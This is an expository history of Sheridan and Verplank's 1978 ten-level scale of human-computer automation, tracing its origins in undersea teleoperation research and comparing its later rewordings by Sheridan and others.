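# The 1978 Ten-Level Automation Scale: Its Versions, Its Copies and How It Became Canonical

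## What a scale of automation levels is for

A scale of levels of automation is an ordered list of the ways a person and a computer can divide a piece of work, from the person doing all of it to the computer doing all of it. The best-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and William Verplank published it in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report for the US Navy. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and usually an arm, which a person controls from a distance. Researchers have since applied the scale to collision warnings in aircraft, diagnostic software and photocopiers.

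The scale came out of work on how one person can oversee a machine that partly runs itself. It also bears on which jobs to give to people and which to machines, a question engineers and psychologists had argued over since the 1950s.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, watches it carry them out and steps in when necessary. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop that Sheridan chaired for the US National Research Council. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. How closely the supervisor has to follow the work depends on how capable the staff are.

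Their simplest example is a lift whose door closes by itself. When an attendant sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open", the door reverses. The automatic part is only a set of electrical relays, but the lift already has a routine that runs without help, a person watching it, and a button that overrides it.

Supervisors of larger systems have more to do. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of five steps, in which the supervisor plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result for the next round of planning. The lift attendant only monitors and intervenes. Undersea work can require all five steps, and it also shows why people would want to control a machine this way.

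A remote underwater vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which is slow. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, an MIT report based on Thurston Brooks's master's thesis, estimated a delay of one second for every 1,600 metres of depth, and another two seconds for a coarse video picture to arrive in full. They cited experiments on manipulation in space in which a time delay made tasks take at least four times as long. An operator who steers an arm by watching it sees its movements late. The delay does much less harm if the operator instead sends a short coded order and a computer on the vehicle works out the movements from its own sensors.

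Brooks's system, which he called SUPERMAN, put this into practice with a mechanical arm in the laboratory. One program took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and built up a list of commands by pressing labelled buttons. The arm then worked alone. It gripped the nut with a set force, gave it half a turn and tugged outwards. If the resistance was above a set level, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. Once the resistance fell below that level, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could interrupt at any time by moving the manual controls or pressing a stop button.

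Sheridan and Hennessy use "supervisory control" in its strict sense for cases like this, where the computer acts on new information with only a general authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that just condenses data for a display, or one that turns an operator's command into detailed movements without checking the outcome.

Brooks also tested whether supervisory control helped when there was no delay and the view was good. The tasks included fetching a tool, removing a nut, operating a valve and digging in plastic beads that stood in for the sea floor. Supervisory control improved performance over every form of manual control except a "master/slave" arm that copies the movements of the operator's hand and lets the operator feel the forces at the other end. So even in one laboratory, with one arm, the gain from handing work to the computer depended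 on how good the manual control was.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines is called function allocation, and its founding document is older than any of this. In 1951 ten researchers, with the psychologist Paul Fitts as editor, produced *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report is famous for a list of eleven statements, six about what people do better and five about what machines do better. People in the field call it the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on dividing work between people and computers, reproduces it. In paraphrase it runs:

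| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint sights and sounds | responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including computation |
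| inductive reasoning | complex operations that involve doing many things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

The original comparison was with "present-day machines", meaning those of 1951, so any line of it could become outdated as machines improved. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), Sheridan calls the list obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outpace people in several of the categories. The book's copy of the list omits routine tasks, doing many things at once, and the words "present-day".

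The Fitts list has been criticized for more than its age. Inagaki describes three traditional ways to allocate functions. A designer can compare people and machines and give each function to whichever does it better, which is the approach the Fitts list encourages. The designer can also automate everything that technology allows and leave people the rest, or automate only where a machine costs less than a worker. Designers who use either of the last two methods ignore the person altogether, which may leave the operator unsure who is responsible for what. The comparison method treats people better, but critics Inagaki cites found the list too general and lacking in numbers. Sheridan objected in 2002 that using it properly takes data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. He wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do well but stop treating the two as competitors,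 since they complement each other.

The list has survived all this because a simple list that roughly fits most people's experience is hard to displace, even when nobody can design a cockpit from it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* explains its persistence using criteria that philosophers of science use to appraise theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. Researchers also still test the list. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol and Prendergast (2026) ran an experiment on allocating functions in a physical task that a person and a robot perform together.

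### Sharing and trading control

Inagaki's more basic objection is that all three methods fix the division of functions between operator and machine in advance. An operator may be better than the machine at some function when fresh, and worse after a long shift or under time pressure. The designer therefore has to ask who does what and when.

In airline flying, steering an aircraft along its route and managing its height are separate functions. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. In the climb they may keep steering and leave height to the automation, and in cruise they often hand over both. On the descent they may take one back. A designer who had to assign each function permanently to the pilots or the automation would have four possible designs, and Inagaki finds none of them practical.

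The pilots and the automation in this example trade control, meaning that they take turns performing the whole function. Trading raises questions such as when the handover should happen and who decides on it. SUPERMAN's nut program is also a trade, because the operator gives up the arm briefly and then gets it back.

When a person and a computer share control, they work on the same function at the same time. Inagaki distinguishes three forms, all familiar from cars. Power steering extends what the driver can do. A lane-keeping system that adds a little torque to the wheel relieves the driver of some effort. When the car holds its speed while the driver steers, the two partition the job. In an example from Brooks and Sheridan that would suit a teleoperator, the computer keeps the arm's hand level so that a liquid does not spill, while the operator moves the hand.

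The distinction between sharing and trading control concerns timing, not how much the computer does. A lane-keeping system shares control whether it only nudges the wheel or does nearly all the steering. To describe that difference, engineers needed a measure of degree.

### Levels of automation

According to Sheridan's 2017 book, he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion of the time that systems either were automated or were not. He was writing almost forty years later, and his recollection does not establish how common the notion was. Documents from the 1970s do confirm that the MIT group was already thinking of automation in degrees. The abstract of the 1978 report treats the operator's control of the machine "as a function of degree of automation". A diagram in Brooks and Sheridan plots how predictable a task is against a line from entirely manual to entirely automated.

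The yes-or-no view fails even for ordinary equipment. Inagaki borrows the example of a photocopier that can sort and staple, sort without stapling, or leave both jobs to the user. One cannot say whether the copier is automated without knowing which mode the user has chosen. Sheridan and Hennessy observed something similar in nuclear power plants, where an electronic system triggered the emergency measures for extreme faults, while the human supervisor took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures alone.

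A level of automation is a step on a scale of how a person and a computer divide decisions and actions. For example, when a car crosses a city at a low level of automation, the driver studies a map and picks the roads, and the computer at most displays which roads are open. At a middle level, the computer compares routes and proposes one, but the car follows it only if the driver agrees. At a high level, the computer picks the route and drives it, and the passenger learns the route only during the journey. All three journeys might use the same streets, but they differ in how the route was chosen and what the person could have done about it before the car moved off.

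A level of automation applies to a particular function. A car can choose its own route while the driver does the braking, so it may rank high on the scale for one function and at the bottom for another. In a 2000 article, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made this systematic by grading four types of automation separately.

Placing a real system on the scale takes some judgement. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which calls out an instruction such as "climb" when another aircraft comes too close. It cannot move the controls, and pilots may disregard it if they are certain that it is wrong. Inagaki therefore puts it at level 4 of the ten, where the computer suggests a single course of action. He also notes that pilots have five seconds to start the manoeuvre. The scale records who may decide but not how hard it is to reject the computer's suggestion,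 so a navigation app would also be at level 4, although its user can ignore a suggestion for as long as she likes.

A scale of automation levels lets engineers argue about how much to automate a single function, rather than only whether the whole aircraft should be more automated. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, in Colombia, after its pilots responded at once to a terrain warning but did not retract a speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that automatically retracted the brake at full thrust could have prevented the crash. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and an extended speed brake together. His proposal raises the level of automation for that one action and leaves the rest of the flying unchanged.

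The scale does not, however, help with choosing a level. Its order does not imply that a higher level is better, safer or more suitable for a given job. Critics have complained about this, and Sheridan replied in 2017 that he and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for design. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a joint history by several of the field's researchers, describes later research on the question. Parasuraman writes there that Sheridan's model of supervisory control provided a basis for this research, and that from the mid-1980s researchers proposed letting the division of work shift with the demands of the task. The US Navy then funded experiments, which found benefits for operators' workload and alertness but did not settle which method of shifting the work is best.

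People who cite the ten levels do not all cite the same text, because the scale exists in several wordings, some by Sheridan and some by others. These differ in content as well as length. The most quoted wording is in the 2000 article, which appeared twenty-two years after the first version.

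## The table in the 1978 Navy report

The earliest version of the ten levels is a short table in a 188-page survey of undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank wrote the survey at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory under contract N00014-77-C-0256. It covers work from 15 March 1977 to 14 June 1978 and has the accession number ADA057655 in US government catalogues. Although the report became famous for this table, the abstract in its catalogue entry does not mention ten levels, and the keywords include "teleoperators", "underwater communications" and "supervisory controls" but not "automation".

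### A survey for the Navy

The abstract describes the report as a review. Sheridan and Verplank began with the vehicles and tasks, then covered the relative roles of people and computers, hardware, software, and what researchers knew about how well people control manipulators. They ended with theoretical models and a list of research needs. The abstract lists no experiment on levels of automation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a critique of the idea of levels, traces the scale to "a teleoperation study with underwater robots", which could suggest that Sheridan and Verplank had tried out ten arrangements on real machines.

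The Office of Naval Research, which had a practical interest in the subject, funded the work. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory, recorded that the Office sponsored Sheridan's research on supervisory control for undersea teleoperators. This appears in the Center's report on a manipulator it was building for a submersible that had no cable. The engineers who fitted the arm to a vehicle planned to put one computer on the surface and another on board, so that little data had to pass between them, and they cited Sheridan and Verplank for the concept. Another report under the MIT contract, *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, describes an arm that a person steered by hand while a computer made it follow a moving object. The survey with the ten levels was one product of a programme that mostly built and tested equipment.

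The report is "unpublished" only in the sense that Sheridan and Verplank never turned it into a journal article or a book. The US government's technical information service indexed it in 1978, and the National Technical Reports Library still offers it as a download. *Levels of automation*, an entry in the oil industry encyclopedia PetroWiki, gives the address of a second copy at the Defense Technical Information Center. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution keeps a copy dated 15 July 1978 in its archives, where any researcher may consult it.

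Anyone could therefore get the original table, but few authors seem to have reproduced it in full. Johnson and colleagues observe that people often cite the 1978 work but usually print a condensed version of its three-page table.

### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank titled the table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", so it covers one choice and the action that follows from it, such as deciding where a mechanical arm on the sea floor should take hold of a pipe. It does not cover a whole dive, which contains hundreds of such steps.

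The table has a row for each level and three columns. The first column describes in a phrase how the person and the computer interact. The second lists what the person does and the third what the computer does, with arrows between them showing which function leads to which. Sheridan and Verplank built the rows from a small set of functions, which Johnson and colleagues list as request options, get options, select action, approve action, start action and tell. Sheridan and Verplank noted in a footnote that other variations were possible.

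The table below paraphrases the original's ten rows and rearranges their contents by function to show who does what at each level. A dash means the level has no such step.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who selects the action | Who approves it | Who starts it | Who reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | person | – | person | – |
| 2 | computer | person | – | person | – |
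| 3 | computer | person, after a suggestion from the computer | – | person | – |
| 4 | computer | computer | person | person | – |
| 5 | computer | computer | person | computer | – |
| 6 | computer | computer | person, who has notice and time to stop it | computer | – |
| 7 | computer | computer | – | computer | computer, always |
| 8 | computer | computer | – | computer | computer, if the person asks |
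| 9 | computer | computer | – | computer | computer, if it decides that the person should know |
| 10 | computer, if it decides that the job should be done | computer | – | computer | computer, if it decides that the person should know |

At level 1, the operator looks at the video picture, works out where the arm could grip the pipe, picks a place and gives the order. Sheridan and Verplank described this as the person doing the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. Johnson and colleagues describe level 1 as the person handling the task without automation, and slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, have "no automation" in brackets at this level. In the 1978 version, however, a computer may already be moving the arm, and level 1 is the bottom of the scale because the person makes the whole decision.

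At level 2 the operator asks for options and the computer works them out, such as reaching the pipe with the arm from above or from the left. The operator then chooses one and starts the movement. At level 3 the computer also recommends an option, which the operator is free to ignore.

Levels 3 and 4 are similar but differ in who selects the grip. At level 3 the computer recommends a grip and the operator chooses from the options, while at level 4 the computer makes the selection and the operator either carries it out or does not. At both levels nothing happens until the operator starts the movement, so the two would be the same in practice for someone who always followed the recommendation.

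The operator starts the movement at level 4, and the computer starts it at level 5. At level 5 the operator approves the grip and the computer then closes the claw. This is the highest level at which the computer must wait for the operator's approval. At level 6 the computer selects a grip and notifies the operator early enough for the operator to prevent the movement.

From level 7 upwards, the computer finds, selects and starts the action without the operator. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in when the computer tells the operator what it did. It always reports at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9.

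Level 10 is the only level at which the computer also decides whether the job should be done at all. As at level 9, it decides whether to tell the operator, so the operator may receive a report even at the top of the 1978 table.

The steps between the levels are therefore of different kinds. One step moves the choice of action from the person to the computer, another lets the computer start the action, and two others change only the rule for reporting. Nothing in the table makes these steps equal in size. Raising a system from level 4 to level 5 lets the computer act by itself once it has permission. Raising it from level 8 to level 9 removes the operator's right to an answer, which might matter more if the arm has just damaged the pipe.

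### Level 6 as a worked example

Johnson and colleagues redrew the row for level 6 to show how much detail the original held. The original row ends when the action starts. Their only change was to add the reporting functions from level 8, so that one row would contain every kind of function. They justified the addition by the footnote about variations.

The redrawn row has this sequence:

| What the person does | What the computer does |
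|---|---|
| requests options | gets options |
| requests that the computer select an action | selects an action |
| approves the action | starts the action |
| requests a report (from level 8) | tells the person what it did (from level 8) |

The operator of the undersea arm would first ask the computer for possible grips, and the computer would find them. The operator would then ask it to choose one, and it would choose the grip from above. After giving notice, the computer would close the claw unless the operator prevented it. If the operator asked afterwards, the computer would report what it had done. Johnson and colleagues draw the links in the first three pairs as solid arrows, meaning that one function makes the next possible or prevents it. The link for the computer's report is dashed because the job can finish without it.

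This row's functions do not match its description. In the description, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", so the operator must be watching the computer's plans while it prepares to act and must have some way to stop it. But as Johnson and colleagues point out, the row has no stop function. The person's column instead has "approve action", which would suit level 5 just as well. A reader who goes by the functions could think that the computer needs the operator's approval, although under the description it can act unless the operator stops it.

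Johnson and colleagues suggest that the omission comes from simplification. The MIT group was familiar with stopping a machine, and SUPERMAN had a stop button that kept the arm still until the operator either told it to continue or returned the system to standby. Taking over by hand needed a separate procedure because the hand control and the arm were usually in different positions. A column entry reading "stop" would not have covered these details, but it would have shown designers that the function had to exist.

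SUPERMAN had a command that worked a little like level 6. It let an operator writing a program insert a branch that the arm would follow unless the operator pressed a different button while the program was running. The match is incomplete because the operator chose the default branch in advance, whereas at level 6 the computer selects the action. Still, the command shows that programming a machine to go ahead unless someone objected was ordinary in the same laboratory.

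The phrase "in plenty of time" also doesn't specify how much notice the operator gets. A designer could allow two seconds or two minutes and claim to have built level 6, although two seconds would be hard to defend as "plenty". Later versions of the scale instead give the operator a "restricted time" to veto, which emphasizes that the time is limited rather than ample.

### What the columns and arrows add

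Most condensed lists have one line per level, and the computer is the subject of nearly every line. Johnson and colleagues object that such a list hides that two parties are taking part. The 1978 layout gives the person and the computer a column each. Someone designing a control room for level 5 could read down the person's column and find that the operator needs a way to ask for options, ask for a selection and approve it. A line such as "the computer executes that suggestion if the human approves" includes only the approval.

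The columns also show who starts the exchange. Only the person can request options, and only the computer can tell. From this, Johnson and colleagues infer an assumption that Sheridan and Verplank did not spell out, that the person is a supervisor who starts the activity and then has a duty to monitor it. Level 10 fits less well, because there the computer decides whether the job should be done. The inference is reasonable at the other levels, and it agrees with the staff-and-supervisor picture behind supervisory control. A one-line list could describe a computer that offers unrequested suggestions, as a collision warning does, and a reader could not tell that this differs from the arrangement in the table.

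The layout also shows that the functions can be recombined. The computer's duty to report appears only at levels 7 to 10, but an operator who approves a grip at level 5 would presumably like to know whether it held. Each of the three reporting rules at levels 7, 8 and 9 could be added to level 5 or level 6, giving six more sensible arrangements that have no number on the scale. Johnson and colleagues' redrawn row is one of them. The ten levels are better understood as a selection of the possible combinations than as a complete list, a point already made in the footnote.

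The arrows have a drawback, because they put the functions in a fixed order in which a person asks, the computer answers, the person approves and the computer starts. That order suits a single choice about a pipe, but Johnson and colleagues object that in most teamwork the partners act at the same time. Their example is level 6, where the operator has to keep checking the computer's activity while it goes on. The diagram has no way to show this continuous watching, because its arrows run from one discrete act to the next.

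### The conference paper from the same project

The MIT project also produced a conference paper in 1978, which shares some sentences word for word with the report but does not include the table of ten levels. The paper has a scheme of sharing and trading control that also appears in the report. De Winter, who studies automated driving at Delft University of Technology, quotes the report's definition of sharing and credits Sheridan and Verplank as the first to address the subject.

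The scheme starts with the operator, who gives commands, observes displays and imagines what might happen. Commands and displays can be symbolic, like typed words, or analogic, like a joystick whose movement resembles the movement it produces. The operator uses them in four supervisory roles, which match the steps in Sheridan and Hennessy's later cycle except that learning is not included.

A computer can share control with the operator, either to relieve the operator or to extend what the operator can do, as in Inagaki's examples from cars. It can also have sole control, either to replace the operator or to back the operator up by standing ready to take over in case of failure. Intervention, in these terms, trades control back to the person.

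The scheme does not produce a ranking. A computer that backs up an operator, for instance, could do so at several of the ten levels, so anyone describing a real teleoperator would need both the scheme and the table. The paper's authors wrote that the scheme had no corresponding quantitative theory but had helped them think about which forms of computer aid to program into an experimental system.

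### What Sheridan and Verplank claimed for the table

Level 10, at which the computer acts by its own decision, completes the table's range of possibilities and is not a forecast or a goal. Sheridan and Verplank did not expect anyone to build such a system for the sea floor soon. They thought autonomous robots had some appeal for undersea tasks that come up only once. But they wrote, in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, that engineers "simply" did not have such devices or the understanding to build them.

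The conference paper gives the reasons for this caution. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, or going beyond them at serious risk to their lives. Unmanned vehicles had begun to erode the divers' advantages, leaving manipulation, sensing and thinking, and computers were changing those too. Fixed automation can do the undersea tasks that are always the same, but many differ each time. Unreliable equipment is also very expensive under water, as in aerospace, which argues for conservative design. The most immediate and reliable course was therefore to add modest computer help to teleoperators and keep the person's senses, memory and judgement, at least for the higher levels of planning and control.

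A designer following that advice in 1978 would have worked mainly in the lower half of the table, where the computer offers options or carries out what the operator has approved. This is an inference, since the advice does not mention level numbers. It explains why the table needed so many levels below full automation, since few would have been needed if the only choice had been between a diver working by hand and a robot that nobody could build.

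Sheridan and Verplank expected computers to replace some human functions in the long run and to put more demand on others, so that "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish". On this view, moving up the scale changes the operator's work as well as reducing it. Supervising a level 6 arm, for instance, takes a kind of attention that steering a level 1 arm does not.

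The table's title also limited their claim to a single elemental step, and SUPERMAN's program for removing a nut shows why that limit is important. The decision to run the program was at level 1, since the operator assembled the commands and started them. Once the program was running, the computer decided after each half turn whether the nut needed another. It followed the operator's rule but did not ask for approval, which puts that decision at level 7 or above. Assigning one level to the whole program would be a mistake, because the program contains more than one elemental step.

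Johnson and colleagues argue that researchers later made this mistake on a large scale. They say the levels came to describe all the activity of complex systems, including teams of people and machines, although Sheridan and Verplank had only a single step in mind. Level 10 in the original scale means full autonomy in one decision, so a robot could be at level 10 for choosing a grip and still depend on people for everything else.

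Sheridan later wrote that, "surprisingly", the published level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected", a remark that Johnson and colleagues quote.

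## Sheridan's own restatements, 1980 to 2017

Sheridan kept writing about people and automation for almost four decades after the Navy report. He reworded the scale whenever he used it, and published versions with six, ten and nine levels. Some level numbers changed meaning between versions, so anyone who reports a result for "level 3" needs to name the version it came from. He also wrote several pieces on closely related subjects without using the scale, two of them soon after 1978.

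### Alienation and supervision without a scale

In 1980 Sheridan published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. In *Automation as alien*, an article for the air traffic control magazine *HindSight*, Sheridan (2014) recalled arguing that users often do not understand how an automated system works or why it is doing what it is doing, so they do not quite trust it. By his account, he also argued that users sometimes expect the system to know more than it does, which gets them into trouble when conditions are unusual. His summary does not mention levels.

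He treated the same theme more fully in an undated note for human factors specialists, who study how equipment suits its users. *Automation* lists a dozen forms of alienation, including deskilling, separation from the task, misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility. Sheridan also called it "silly" to regard automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, since the two together do better than either alone. The ten levels illustrate that point, but he made it without using them. One reason may be that alienation does not depend on the level of automation. A worker could lose skills at level 5, approving one suggestion after another, as easily as at level 9.

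The scale is also absent from the report of a National Research Council workshop that Sheridan chaired in 1983. The workshop brought nine experts to Sarasota, Florida, for two days to discuss how to study supervisory control. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the 1978 survey, was one of the sponsors. In the report, Sheridan and Hennessy used "levels of control" to mean the positions of computers in a chain of command, where one computer deals with the human supervisor and others below it each control a particular task. One of the report's two tables matches the supervisor's five functions to four conditions of a plant, such as normal running and faults, and the other compares settings for research. Neither ranks how much the computer decides, although Sheridan and Hennessy remarked that systems differ markedly in whether the person or the computer performs a given function.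 Six years after the Navy report, Sheridan does not seem to have regarded the ten levels as a standard tool.

### Six degrees for telerobots

Sheridan used a scale again in an essay on telerobots, which are robots that do simple tasks by themselves while a remote supervisor gives them instructions and receives their reports. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) reprints the essay, which is much older than that date. He mentions the 1988 shooting down of an airliner over the Persian Gulf and treats 1970 to 1985 as the recent past, so the essay probably dates from the end of the 1980s, a few years before his best-known rewording.

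Near the end he sets out "a scale of successive degrees of automation" with six steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. The human worker does the whole task.
2. The computer suggests several actions and names the best one, which the telerobot carries out if the person approves.
3. The telerobot acts at a particular time unless the person disapproves.
4. The telerobot decides, acts and always reports to the person.
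5. The telerobot decides and acts, and reports if it decides that the person should know.
6. The telerobot decides, acts and reports, and "ignores the human".

The second step covers levels 2 to 5 of the 1978 table, so receiving a list of options, receiving a recommendation and approving an action no longer have separate numbers. Sheridan also left out the case in which the computer reports only when asked. The top step is hard to interpret, because a telerobot that ignores the person would seem to have nobody to report to. The word "reports" may be left over from level 10 of the 1978 table, where the computer could still decide whether to inform the operator.

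Sheridan's purpose explains some of the cuts. Just before the scale, he discusses how telerobots might alienate workers. An operator may not understand what the machine plans to do next, may come to feel inferior to it, or may stop taking responsibility for what it does. He then presents the scale as a way of asking "how much to trust the telerobot". The point at which the machine may move without permission matters more to that question than the three ways of giving advice, so it makes sense that he compressed the advice and kept the steps above it.

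The unit of analysis also changed. The 1978 table covered one decision at a time, but the essay's first step is a worker doing "the whole task", and Sheridan goes on to ask what mix of people and machines would best produce goods and satisfy workers. So Sheridan himself began the stretching of the scale that Johnson and colleagues later blamed on other researchers. He also left the 1978 report out of the essay's references, so a reader who met the scale in the essay could not trace it to the original table.

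The essay contains another list of six items, which is easy to confuse with the scale. It describes stages in the development of telerobotics, from an operator who handles the work directly to one person who supervises several processes through several computers. Those stages concern the equipment between the operator and the work, so an operator at the last stage might still approve every action.

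### The 1992 wording

The version that other researchers adopted appeared in Sheridan's book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). It returns to ten levels and gives each a single line. Inagaki reproduces it as "a simplified version" of the 1978 scale and takes his definitions of sharing and trading control from the same book. The table below paraphrases the 1992 lines and sets them beside the 1978 scale.

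| Level | 1992 wording, in paraphrase | Difference from the 1978 table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help and the person does everything. | In 1978 the computer could carry out what the person had decided. |
| 2 | The computer offers every possible action. | The computer's part is the same, but the line omits the person's choice. |
| 3 | It reduces the choice to a few. | In 1978 it recommended one of the options it had found. |
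| 4 | It suggests one. | In 1978 it selected one, and the person carried it out or did not. |
| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if the person approves. | None of substance. |
| 6 | It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. | In 1978 the person had "plenty of time" to stop it. |
| 7 | It acts automatically and must then inform the person. | None of substance. |
| 8 | It informs the person only if asked. | None of substance. |
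| 9 | It informs the person only if it decides to. | None of substance. |
| 10 | It decides everything and acts by itself, "ignoring the human". | In 1978 it could still report, and it explicitly decided whether to do the job. |

The 1992 wording no longer has separate columns for the person and the computer. The only actions it still lists for the person are doing everything at level 1, approving at level 5, vetoing at level 6 and asking for a report at level 8. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and a designer has to infer that somebody must then perform it.

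### How the lines join

Lines 2 to 9 form a single sentence that starts with "The computer offers". Inagaki's copy preserves this by indenting lines 3 to 9 under line 2. Lines 2 and 4 end with "and", which adds to what the computer has already done. Lines 3 and 5 to 8 end with "or", which introduces an alternative.

The sentence therefore has three parts. The computer offers a full set of actions. It then either shortens the list or suggests one action. If it suggests one, it handles the suggestion in one of five ways, from waiting for approval to acting and reporting only when it sees fit. Line 5 by itself has no subject and nothing for "that suggestion" to refer to. Read with the earlier parts, level 5 is a computer that offers the alternatives, suggests one and carries it out with the person's approval.

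Level 8 is the worst to quote alone. Line 7 covers both acting and reporting, while line 8 covers only reporting. The "or" between them replaces only the reporting half of line 7, so a level 8 computer still acts automatically but reports only on request. The punctuation does not show this. Someone who copied only line 8 could apply it to a computer that had acted with the person's approval, which belongs to level 5.

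Carrying every earlier line forward does not work either. A level 7 computer would then offer the operator a complete set of actions, suggest one, and carry it out whatever the operator thought. In the 1978 table, a level 7 computer simply does the whole job. The reader has to judge which earlier lines still apply, a problem the 1978 table avoided by setting out each row from first step to last.

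### Decisions that no longer fit

The change at level 1 left some cases without a level. Under the 1978 wording, an operator who decided unaided where the undersea arm should grip and left the joint movements to a computer was at level 1. Under the 1992 wording, that operator is not at level 1, because the computer helps, or at level 2, because it offers no alternatives. The decision to run SUPERMAN's nut program has no level for the same reasons.

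Level 1 had changed from a person who makes the whole decision to a person who does all the work. The older meaning partly survives in a list that PetroWiki labels "revised", in which the person at level 1 does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine".

Levels 2, 3 and 4 came to differ in the number of options, from all of them to a few to one, whereas levels 3 and 4 of the 1978 table had differed in who made the selection.

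Level 4 of the 1992 wording, read together with level 2, describes a computer that offers a complete set of actions and suggests one, which is almost exactly level 3 of the 1978 table. Read on its own, it could equally describe the old level 4. The new level 3, a shortlist without a recommendation, has no row of its own in the 1978 table. It would probably have counted as level 2, since the computer finds the options and the person does the rest.

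Inagaki's treatment of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, shows how this affects a classification. He puts a program at level 2 or 3 if it displays several plausible diagnoses, each with a figure for how strongly the program supports it, and at level 4 if it displays only the best-supported one. Under the 1992 wording, one can classify these programs by counting the diagnoses on the screen. Under the 1978 wording, the first program is harder to classify, because one has to decide whether a high figure beside one diagnosis amounts to a recommendation. The newer wording is easier to apply, but it leaves out whether the person or the program made the choice, which matters to anyone who has to answer for the decision.

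The top level was narrower in 1992 than in 1978. An undersea robot that notices a leaking pipe, decides to close a valve, closes it and messages its operator would have been at level 10 in 1978, because it decided both that the job should be done and that the operator should know. Under the 1992 wording, level 9 fits it better, because it has not ignored the operator. The 1978 level 10 also separated a computer that decides whether to act from one with less initiative, which decides only how to act. The 1992 phrase "decides everything" covers that difference only by implication, and "ignoring" is more prominent.

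### Nine levels for air traffic controllers

Sheridan's next well-known list appeared in his 2000 article with Parasuraman and Wickens. He discussed function allocation again in *Humans and Automation* (2002). In 2003, Inagaki cited that book for the Fitts list but took the ten levels from the 1992 book. Other researchers had evidently begun to settle on particular wordings while Sheridan kept working on the ideas.

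In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (2011), Sheridan set out to sharpen the distinctions between the terms in his title as researchers then used them. Three years later, in *HindSight*, he returned to the distinction between adaptive and adaptable automation. Automation is adaptive if it changes how it works according to something it measures, such as the aircraft's speed or the density of traffic, and adaptable if a person has to make the change. He thought nearly all automation in aviation was adaptable, meaning a pilot or controller sets its mode and is responsible for the choice. None of his scales has a number for that choice, because each level describes an arrangement already in place.

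The *HindSight* article was for working pilots and controllers. Sheridan presents the scale there as a reply to a long-running argument over whether operators should stay "in the loop" or become managers of automation, which he thought was "not a binary choice". The table he printed has nine levels, each with its own subject. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It suggests many ways to do the task.
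3. It puts the alternatives in order of priority.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It chooses a method, acts and always informs the person.
8. It chooses a method and acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It chooses a method, acts and ignores the person.

This format fixes most of the problems caused by the joined sentence. Someone who copies only line 8 can now tell that the computer chooses and acts, but line 5 still depends on the recommendation in line 4.

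Two of the advisory levels changed again. At level 2, "many" actions replaced the "complete set", an easier standard to meet because no designer can be sure of having listed every possible action. Level 3 became a ranking, which can contain every option, unlike the 1992 shortlist. It comes close to the 1978 version because the top item is in effect a recommendation.

Sheridan also removed the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the person. In the telerobot essay he had kept that level and dropped the one at which it reports on request. He apparently found the three reporting rules the easiest part of the scale to do without, although he did not always drop the same one. The table below shows how his choices changed the numbering. A dash means that the arrangement has no level of its own.

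| What the computer does | 1978 | Late 1980s | 1992 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the decision entirely to the person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| offers options | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| reduces the options to a few | – | – | 3 | – |
| ranks the options | – | – | – | 3 |
| offers options and recommends one | 3 | – | 4 | 4 |
| selects one action, which the person may carry out | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| acts if the person approves | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
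| acts unless the person objects | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| acts and always reports | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| acts and reports on request | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| acts and reports if it sees fit | 9 | 5 | 9 | – |
| acts at the top of the scale | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

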